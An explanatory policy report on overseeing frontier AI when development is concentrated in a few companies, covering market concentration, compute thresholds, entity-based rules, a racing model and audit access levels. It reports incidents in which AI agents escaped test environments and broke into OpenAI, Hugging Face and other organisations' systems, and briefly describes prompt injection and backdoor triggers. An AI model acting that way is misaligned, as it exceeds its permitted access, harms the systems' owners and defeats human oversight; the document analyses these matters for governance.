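# AI safety oversight when frontier development is concentrated in a few companies

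## What concentration and oversight mean

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability. These few companies hold most of the information an outsider would need to judge whether their models are safe. Between May and July 2026, for example, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during internal training and security tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A regulator could hardly have learned of the May traffic except from OpenAI.

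Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold the models, computing power, money and skilled people that frontier development needs. Oversight is the ability of someone outside a company to detect a serious safety problem, challenge the decision behind it and have it stopped or corrected. Each term covers several different things, and much disagreement about AI policy comes from failing to distinguish them.

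### The layers of concentration

Frontier AI depends on chips, data centres, models, capital and a fairly small number of researchers and engineers. Each of these layers has its own leading companies. Nvidia dominates the sale of AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon own enormous data centres, while OpenAI has some of the strongest models in the world but owns very little of the hardware it runs on. A claim that AI is concentrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

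Concentration also differs from monopoly, where a single seller can raise prices without losing its customers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for large AI models, found strong competition among developers in September 2024. The two top-ranked models were so similar that users preferred the leader only about 52% of the time, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Developers can compete this hard on price even when a near-monopoly supplies their chips. By an estimate the study cites, Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that most developers train on.

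Market share is a poor proxy for political power, because a company with a small share can still lobby effectively. Korinek and Vipra expect that if a company built a system able to do any cognitive task a human can do, control of the market would also bring unprecedented social and political power. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class the concentration of power as a systemic risk of AI, meaning a harm that comes from how the technology fits into economies and governments and can occur without any single system misbehaving.

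A state can also centralise development deliberately, using laws or budgets to put the work into one national project or a few licensed ones. The cause is then a government decision rather than the costs and contracts that produce market concentration. The government could still buy every chip from a private supplier.

### How to measure it

Economists usually summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

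H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in per cent, the index runs from near zero (very many tiny companies) to 10,000 (one company with everything). Squaring gives large companies extra weight. Suppose three developers take 70%, 20% and 10% of revenue and use 40%, 35% and 25% of the computing power, or compute. The index is 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400 for revenue and 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450 for compute. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about 1.9 by revenue and 2.9 by compute. US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so both results count as high, although revenue is considerably more concentrated than compute.

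The sensible way to measure a model's capability is by its distance from the leader, in points or in months. The index doesn't apply because it is calculated from shares, and a model that scores 159 on a test against a rival's 155 does not hold a share of capability.

The three measures, revenue, compute and capability, can also rank companies differently. Revenue depends on customers and prices, and Meta gave its Llama models away for years. Compute reflects spending on hardware, which developers split between research and serving users. Capability depends on data, methods and people as well as compute. *Leading AI companies*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The best Chinese models are much closer to those two companies' models in capability than the tenfold revenue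 gap would suggest.

The companies that own AI compute are also not always the ones that use it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest providers of rented AI compute, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the in-house labs at Microsoft and Amazon as apparently much less advanced than those at Google and Meta.

### The latest figures

*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 80%. The 98% figure above is higher partly because it counts only graphics processors. The 80% figure may already be out of date, because Google designs its own AI chips, and the computing power of those shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Chip buyers are concentrated too.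 Epoch AI notes that, according to Nvidia's disclosures, four or five customers accounted for roughly half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

Those customers are mostly "hyperscalers", the companies that run the biggest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data leave out some owners, so the increase is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

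Who *uses* the compute is harder to establish. The following estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud providers |
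| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent, SpaceX |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much to say with confidence which was ahead. For these five companies alone, the median figures give an index of about 2,200, equivalent to four and a half companies of equal size. The whole field is larger, and most of the world's AI compute probably goes elsewhere, to advertising systems, cloud customers and other uses.

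Epoch AI compares the models themselves by combining many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data to late May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159, and the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157. These margins of error also overlap, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

The gap between the leading companies and other developers is usually measured by the lag of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, or 8 index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day in that period, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This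 standard is generous to open-weight models. The researchers recalculated the scores many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When they instead required its central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Two further problems push the estimate down. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and closed companies sometimes hold back their best models. A lag of half a year or more seems a safer estimate. This agrees with a later, narrower result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The average lag has also grown slightly from the roughly three months measured over January 2023 to October 2025.

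If an overseer persuades a closed developer to withhold a capability, the delay may last only the few months it takes an open model to catch up, and nobody can recall parameters once they are published. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

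Few organisations of any kind can match the spending of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the amounts change quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an industry newsletter (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), reports that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had passed $65 billion by August.

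The evidence that skilled people are concentrated in a few companies is weaker. Taufer and colleagues report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. The figure is old, and it counts PhDs who joined any company, not just the four or five frontier developers. It is still relevant to oversight, because universities have lost staff and computing power relative to the developers they might study.

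### Why companies cluster at the frontier

Korinek and Vipra start from the cost structure. Training a general model is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays before selling anything. Adapting the model to a particular job costs much less, and answering one more query costs even less. This creates economies of scale, because a developer with more customers can spread the fixed cost across them. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice.

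The fixed cost keeps rising. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year and spending on it about threefold. Developers have found regular relationships between training compute and model performance, known as scaling laws, which make huge investments less risky.

Suppose, for illustration, that sales of frontier models leave $60 billion a year after running costs, and that staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year. Three companies can break even. If the cost of staying triples while that surplus doubles, only two can. The number of companies that survive depends on whether the cost or the surplus grows faster, which Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know.

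Their own work shows how uncertain such predictions are. An earlier version, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), described a tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve at lower cost than two. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead. A year later, fourteen companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. This is only limited evidence against the monopoly forecast, because the original GPT-4 was by then eighteen months old, and passing an old frontier costs much less than staying at the current one. Several smaller developers had also stopped trying to keep up. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, and Amazon and Google struck similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

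Talent and data also reinforce concentration. Researchers want to work where the chips are, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them. Companies with search engines, video sites or social networks have data that others cannot get. Korinek and Vipra add a feedback loop that older industries lacked: a laboratory with better internal models can use them to write code and build the next model faster. If progress does not get harder too quickly, the leader could extend its lead.

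Cloud partnerships let a developer reach the frontier without owning data centres, but they make it dependent on its cloud provider. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider while also developing competing models. They warned that Microsoft could use this leverage to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI now rents from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own.

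### What oversight requires

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, control exists only where identifiable people and institutions can detect serious problems, contest the decisions behind them, and stop or limit the action before the outcome is settled. Those who have this ability must also answer for failing to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor or shut down the system, from institutional control, which is whether an identifiable person has the authority to order it. A working off switch is useless if no one is allowed to use it. Oversight is the part of institutional control held outside the company.

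Oversight has five requirements: information, expertise, independence, authority and time. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead list information, authority, independence and accountability, and treat time as a limit on all four. They treat expertise mainly as something a supervisor may have to borrow from the company. For an outsider, that dependence is serious enough to make expertise a separate requirement. Accountability can be grouped with authority because it gives officials a reason to use their power.

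The OpenAI incident shows why information and expertise are different. Engineers had the signal in May but did not understand it for two months, even though they were specialists with full access. An outside body with the same logs and fewer specialists would probably have done no better.

An overseer's independence depends on who pays it, who appoints it and who can dismiss it. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check any software whose failure could kill astronauts. The energy company Enron, by contrast, paid millions to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited its accounts, and both collapsed. Rosenbacke and colleagues use these cases to argue that evaluators who work inside a laboratory are not independent merely because another organization employs them.

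Authority is the power to make a company do something it would rather not do. Bank supervisors can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally to freezing a product or withdrawing a licence. Regulators do not always use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank failed over a weekend in 2023.

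The time available for review limits every other part of oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review of it. They are concerned about "review debt", where a company starts the next model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building.

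A weakness in one of the five can undo strength in the others. An evaluator may have excellent access, deep knowledge and its own funding, and still only be able to check a company's work and write a report. To stop that work, it also needs authority, and needs it early enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that checking and stopping are badly separated in AI today: companies build and decide, independent evaluators examine and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders. As of October 2026, they could find no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

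### Thirty renters and three owners

Which of two industries is more concentrated can depend on the layer being measured. Suppose that in the first, thirty equal developers all rent from a single cloud provider, and in the second, three equal developers each own their chips. Measured by developers, the first is much less concentrated, with a concentration index of about 333 against 3,333 for the second. At the data-centre layer, the first is more concentrated, with an index of 10,000 for its single provider against 3,333 for the three owners.

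In the thirty-developer world, unlike the other, a single company rents chips to every developer and can cut them all off at once. This provider knows who rents how many chips and for how long, which may be enough to spot a large training run, but it would usually not know whether the resulting model was dangerous. It also lacks the independence and the motive to use its power for safety, since it depends on the developers' rent and may own shares in them or compete with them. A government could give it a motive by law and would need to command only one company, but officials would still have to understand thirty different models and thirty sets of staff. The same chips train new models and serve existing customers, so cutting off a developer to stop a reckless training run might also disable a hospital's software.

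If only three companies develop frontier models and each owns its data centres, an inspector can study each company in depth. That doesn't establish that three developers would behave more safely than thirty. Because they own their data centres, no cloud provider can cut off their computing. A chip supplier could refuse the next delivery, which might slow them over months but wouldn't affect a model already running. An effective stop would have to come from the law or from the developers themselves.

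The number of developers therefore determines little about oversight. The first arrangement offers more potential authority and the second makes information and expertise easier to gather, but neither provides independence or time. The industry mixes the two, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing power while Google, Meta and SpaceX own theirs. Because OpenAI and Anthropic each use several providers, no single provider could shut either of them down.

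### From Bletchley to late 2026

- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union sign a declaration on frontier risks. Britain and the United States each announce a public institute to test advanced models.
- May 2024: At a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish frameworks that say which risks they would treat as intolerable and what they would do about them.
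- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to give the US institute access to major models before and after release.
- February 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
- June 2025: The US Commerce Department turns its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which it renames CAISSI in 2026.
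- August 2025: The European Union's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply. The UN General Assembly establishes an independent scientific panel on AI.
- September 2025: California enacts a law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- May to July 2026: OpenAI's agents break out of their test environments. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searches about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and finds three cases, later four, in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.
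- September 2026: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for the industry to slow the improvement of frontier models and promises outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman commits OpenAI to the same access. Microsoft publishes a draft code of conduct for its models and invites comments. The UN panel warns that containing the OpenAI incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.
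- October 2026: *Who Can Say No?* proposes that evaluators inside the laboratories receive independent funding and, by contract, the power to halt a short list of actions, such as a training run above a stated size.

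## Whether a few developers are easier to oversee than many

Much of AI policy rests on the expectation that a few developers are easier to oversee than many. The case for it has four premises:

- An overseer with a limited staff can study five companies in far more depth than fifty.
- Frontier training needs huge amounts of compute, which is hard to hide and comes from very few suppliers.
- A handful of companies can agree on a safety rule, and check that the others keep it, more easily than a crowd can.
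- A developer with fewer rivals has less reason to skimp on safety in order to finish first.

Each premise could be false while the others are true. Even if all are true, an overseer still needs the independence and authority to act on what it finds.

### Few companies to inspect

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US companies producing frontier systems at five to ten. Governments employ few people who understand these systems, and they can concentrate their effort when there are only a few companies to oversee.

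Existing rules may depend on there being few frontier developers more than their wording suggests. The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications). The European Commission can also designate a model itself. In the working draft *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) suspects that officials rely in practice on knowing who the leaders are. When OpenAI makes a new model, for example, the Commission can decide that the Act covers it. If many more companies reached the frontier, officials would first have to find them. Caputo also worries that UK AISI could run short of evaluators.

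Inspectors have to learn each company's software, security arrangements and chain of command only once, so having fewer developers mostly reduces this initial work. Inspectors may still have a lot to read, because three developers that each train dozens of models and run thousands of agents internally could produce as much material as thirty smaller ones.

### Compute as a lever

Data, algorithms and trained models are all easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes compute the best input for a government to work on. They point to four properties:

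- **Detectability.** A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at once.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed, which they cannot do with talent.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

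A government could use these properties to see who is training large models, to steer computing power towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules. Suppose a law requires cloud providers to report any customer whose rented compute passes a set amount. The regulator could then ask the customer for a safety audit and, if it doesn't arrive, order the provider to withhold further capacity. Sastry and colleagues would leave that decision to the regulator because a provider profits from letting customers continue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests similar rules based on compute, including reports on data-centre use, approval before training and checks before release.

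Other mechanisms would build control into the hardware. A chip could carry a digital licence that the regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop when the licence expires. Chips could also block a very large job until several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues describe the second idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances. A remote off switch would attract hackers, and anyone with a veto over training would hold enormous power, so compute controls could add to the concentration that makes them workable.

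Compute is also only partly visible to outsiders. When Epoch AI compiled a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, several developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. An outsider can see a data centre, or at least its electricity demand, without knowing what is running inside. Overseers can therefore use compute to monitor developers only if they have a legal right to the records.

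### When training compute stops tracking danger

A compute threshold is a proxy for danger, based on the assumptions that models trained with more computing power are more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. The first assumption held fairly well for several years because most improvement came from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text by training on a vast amount of it.

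In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and the model did better when it had more computing time per question. Shortly afterwards, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

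These methods also make training compute harder to define. It is unclear whether the total should include compute used by one model to generate practice problems for another, by a training run that crashes and restarts, or by a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law could settle such questions, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would have reason to count their compute in ways that keep them just below the threshold.

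A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. Epoch AI concludes from its projections that any rule based on training compute must either cover a large number of models or have its threshold raised over time. If the largest training run uses four times as much compute each year, a threshold that only the leader can cross today will be one sixty-fourth of the largest run in three years, and developers far behind the leader will be over it. But one company can release a dozen qualifying models, so the number of companies to inspect could grow much more slowly than the number of models Epoch AI projects.

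Defenders of compute rules have a good answer to part of this. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the cost of reaching a given level of capability, which falls each year, from the cost of reaching the highest level of the day, which has kept rising. As long as extra computing power keeps improving models, the strongest ones will come from the few developers who can afford the most of it, and the threshold only needs to identify those few. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly says that compute may be most useful as an initial filter to pick out models for closer evaluation.

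In January 2025, Caputo considered what would happen if pretraining hit a ceiling. The leaders might stall, leaving more chips for everyone else, and newcomers could catch up and crowd the frontier. Or the new reasoning methods might need so much compute that the large companies kept their lead. Events since then fit the second possibility better. Few organisations can match the leaders' spending on compute, and the average lag of open-weight models has grown slightly. Training compute has become a worse measure of an individual model, but the frontier has not become noticeably more crowded.

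### Rules for companies instead of models

If the companies are easier to identify than their dangerous models, a law could apply to the companies directly. A model-based rule imposes legal duties based on a property of the model, such as its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose an entity-based rule, which imposes duties based on a property of the developer. Their illustrative wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

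Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. It keeps changing its models and the software around them, and much of the danger depends on how it trains, guards and uses them. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank manages itself badly, so supervisors watch the whole institution.

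A rule about models can miss some of these dangers. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own system. Dozens of small models, each below the threshold, might work together on a task that none could do alone. A company might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, with risks that depend on the company's staff and other software. An entity-based law can require the company to report regularly on all such activities, without anyone having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

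Another option is to make dangerous capabilities themselves the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

A company might try to escape an entity-based rule by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have tests for treating commonly controlled companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be easy to spot. Choosing a dollar threshold is a more serious problem. At the rate it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would pass the $1 billion threshold in under ten days. That figure was meant as an example, and legislators can raise it, but it has become outdated quickly for a trigger promoted mainly for its stability. A spending threshold could also miss companies that spend less but still have dangerous models.

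### Capability that spreads

Open-weight models weaken the case for concentration more than any problem with thresholds does. An overseer can watch five companies closely and still have no influence over someone who downloads a capable model and removes its safeguards. Sastry and colleagues point out that running a copy is very hard to detect because it takes far less compute than training the original. Closed models can spread too, if hackers or employees steal the weights. Some specialised systems need little compute even to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task with much less training compute than the best-known general models.

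Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the leading companies would not be enough if highly dangerous capabilities spread widely. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They admit they have no very good answer for risks from models behind the frontier. But they argue that oversight at the frontier would still be necessary, because new dangers appear there first and society needs to learn about them early.

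Concentration gives overseers a head start on each new capability, but little control over it once open-weight models catch up, which probably takes half a year or more. The value of the head start depends on what people can do in that time. It may be long enough to fix a known class of software flaw in the most important systems, but it is much too short to develop and distribute vaccines against a range of engineered diseases.

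### Fewer parties to an agreement

A small group of developers has fewer places to check and fewer suspicions to settle, since either company in any pair may suspect the other of cheating. Five developers form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190. The number of governments that need to take part is also small. Epoch AI found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China, so two governments have jurisdiction over roughly nine-tenths of it.

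A small group is also more vulnerable to a single refusal. If one of three equal developers rejects a limit on training, a third of the field is outside the agreement, compared with a twentieth if one of twenty does. And when the two governments that matter are rivals, having few parties doesn't make them trust each other. How competitors might slow down voluntarily is a separate problem, but a simple model can describe the pressure that discourages them from doing so.

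### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

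A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is large, the more capable team usually wins whatever the others do about safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. To find the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice, suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

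The team now needs ε less capability to beat its strongest rival, whatever the rival's capability. The team's own capability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ, so its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s·e, because the AI works with probability s in both cases and the team receives 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected gain is therefore ε·s·e/μ.

The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In that case, its AI is now ε more likely to fail, so the expected loss is ε/n.

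At equilibrium the two are equal:

s·e/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(n·e)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety, so s = min(1, μ/(n·e)). With μ = e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose s = 0.2, which gives an 80% chance.

The number of teams affects the incentive to cut corners only by changing how much a team stands to lose. Cutting a corner raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams compete. But a team with many competitors would probably have lost anyway, so it risks less of its own success by being careless.

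In this formula, enmity matters exactly as much as the number of teams. Five teams with enmity 0.4 choose the same level of safety as two teams with enmity 1. A policy that cut the field from five teams to two could therefore fail to improve safety if it also made the remaining teams bitter enemies.

### What the result depends on

The model assumes that the race ends when one team wins everything, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so careless losers do no harm. Real developers sell competing products for years, and several could cause serious accidents. If any developer could cause a disaster in the model, a large field might look even worse, since each extra developer would add another possible source.

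Other assumptions exaggerate the pressure to be careless. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, although in practice some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The teams have no regulator, face no lawsuits and cannot bargain with each other. Armstrong and colleagues also hold μ and e fixed when they change n, but a real merger could change both. The percentages are therefore illustrative, and the useful result is the direction of each factor's effect.

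Even that direction can change with what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues examine two further cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ = e = 1, these happen to give the same chance of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own, or all know all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
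| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In the paper's model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more. But when each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can reduce the danger. Only teams that know they are weak take large risks, and when skill matters a lot, a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

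Knowledge in this model means what the teams know, not what an overseer knows, so a confidential report to a regulator leaves the race unchanged. But developers can see from a public ranking how close their rivals are. Sastry and colleagues warn that leaks from compute reports could make racing worse.

### Two close rivals or ten distant ones

When all the capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability s − Δ, which is also the value of overtaking. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team won't overtake if doing so is worth no more than letting the leader win, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is s = Δ/e.

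The formula does not depend on the number of teams, so two close rivals can race harder than ten teams with a clear leader. For example, when e = 1, if two rivals are separated by 0.05, the leader's safety is 0.05 and the chance of disaster is 95%. In a field of ten whose leader is 0.6 ahead, the chance is 40%.

The lead is usually narrower in a large field, because a close second is more likely. With μ = 1, the average lead is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.33 for two teams and 0.09 for ten. If we drew one race of each size at random, the leader of ten would have the wider lead only one time in six. The number of teams is a reasonable guide only when nobody has measured the lead.

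The gap between the leading developers appears small on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Index points can't be converted into the race model's Δ, but a field in which everyone can see that the leaders are close is nearer to the model's dangerous case than to its safe one. There is some evidence of the behaviour the model predicts. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, a briefing from a US advocacy group, states that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. ARI is campaigning for binding rules, and a company can revise a commitment for reasons other than competition. Still, having few developers evidently did not keep those commitments in place.

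### One company's error reaches everyone

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a frontier system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. An attacker might hide instructions in web pages that the system reads, or plant text in its training data that makes it malfunction when it later receives a certain signal. Either could disrupt users across the economy at once, even if the model itself was incapable of anything catastrophic. If the developer also uses a model with hidden faults to train its successors or monitor its security, the faults may spread to other company systems that inspectors had considered sound.

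*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying less on a few general models and instead sending each question to one of thousands of specialised models, chosen by software that compares their strengths. It is a position paper and does not test whether this arrangement is safer. Several of the researchers work for Martian, a company with a commercial interest in such software. Every user would also depend on the software that picks the model.

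Whether many developers are safer than one depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of a severe failure each year, independently of the others. If one developer serves everybody, there is a 2% chance that everybody suffers. With ten developers of equal size, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 18%. But each failure reaches only a tenth of the users, and it is practically impossible for all ten to fail simultaneously.

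Ten developers are better than one when the failure is an outage or a corrupted update, because most users can carry on and the rest can switch. But if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic, a catastrophe is about nine times as likely with ten developers as with one. The assumption that developers fail independently is also doubtful. Developers that use the same chips, cloud providers, training data and published methods can share the same flaw, and then having more companies protects users much less than the calculation suggests.

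To address this danger, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose supervising the largest developers continuously, as governments supervise large banks. That would lower the 2%, but it would also mean that an inspector's mistake about one company could affect nearly everyone who uses AI.

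## What the companies know and outsiders do not

Even an inspector who supervises a frontier developer continuously has to get almost all of the evidence from the developer. The gap between what a developer knows about its systems and what an overseer can find out is called information asymmetry, and it exists in most regulated industries. A drug company knows more about its pills than the regulator does, but a university can buy the pills and run its own trial. Outsiders cannot buy a frontier model's training data, its checkpoints (copies saved during training), its monitoring logs or the records of what it did inside the company.

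Nobody else can recreate that evidence either. A second laboratory would need the training recipe, which is secret, and an enormous amount of compute. The few companies that could afford to try are competitors with little reason to publish what they learn. Even an exact copy of the recipe would produce a slightly different model, and studying that model would not show what the original did on a particular occasion.

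Concentration widens the gap between what the companies know and what outsiders know, because few organisations can repeat the work and the companies hire many of the researchers who might otherwise study them from outside. Adding developers wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap, since each new company could also keep its logs private. Open-weight models help in part, because anyone with the hardware can examine the finished model's internals, but developers rarely publish the training data and logs with it.

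### Levels of access

How much outsiders can establish depends on their level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a model's answers ("black-box"), limited access to its inner workings ("grey-box"), full access to them ("white-box") and access to information about how the company built and uses the model ("outside-the-box"). The table below follows that order and adds a final level that evaluators have asked for more recently.

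| Level of access | What the outsider can do | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the public model | Send prompts and read the answers | The product refuses a given set of requests | The model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Fuller outputs | See probabilities or raw reasoning, and switch off filters | The model itself refuses, without help from a filter | The model is not hiding an ability |
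| Internals and fine-tuning | Read and alter activations, and retrain the model | A thief could not easily draw out a given ability | The company used the model safely last month |
| Documents, staff and training records | Read what the company supplies and ask questions | The company followed its procedures in those cases | The company supplied every relevant case |
| Access like an employee's | Search code and logs, and run new experiments | A problem was rare across training and internal use | Anything the company never recorded |

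The levels don't always build on one another. An auditor might read a company's documents without ever touching the model.

Querying a model can prove that it is able to do something, but is a poor way to prove that it isn't. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from ordinary use, and gets no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a service that answers a billion prompts a day could fail almost a million times a day and still pass this test. The test also doesn't measure how often the model fails under attack, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

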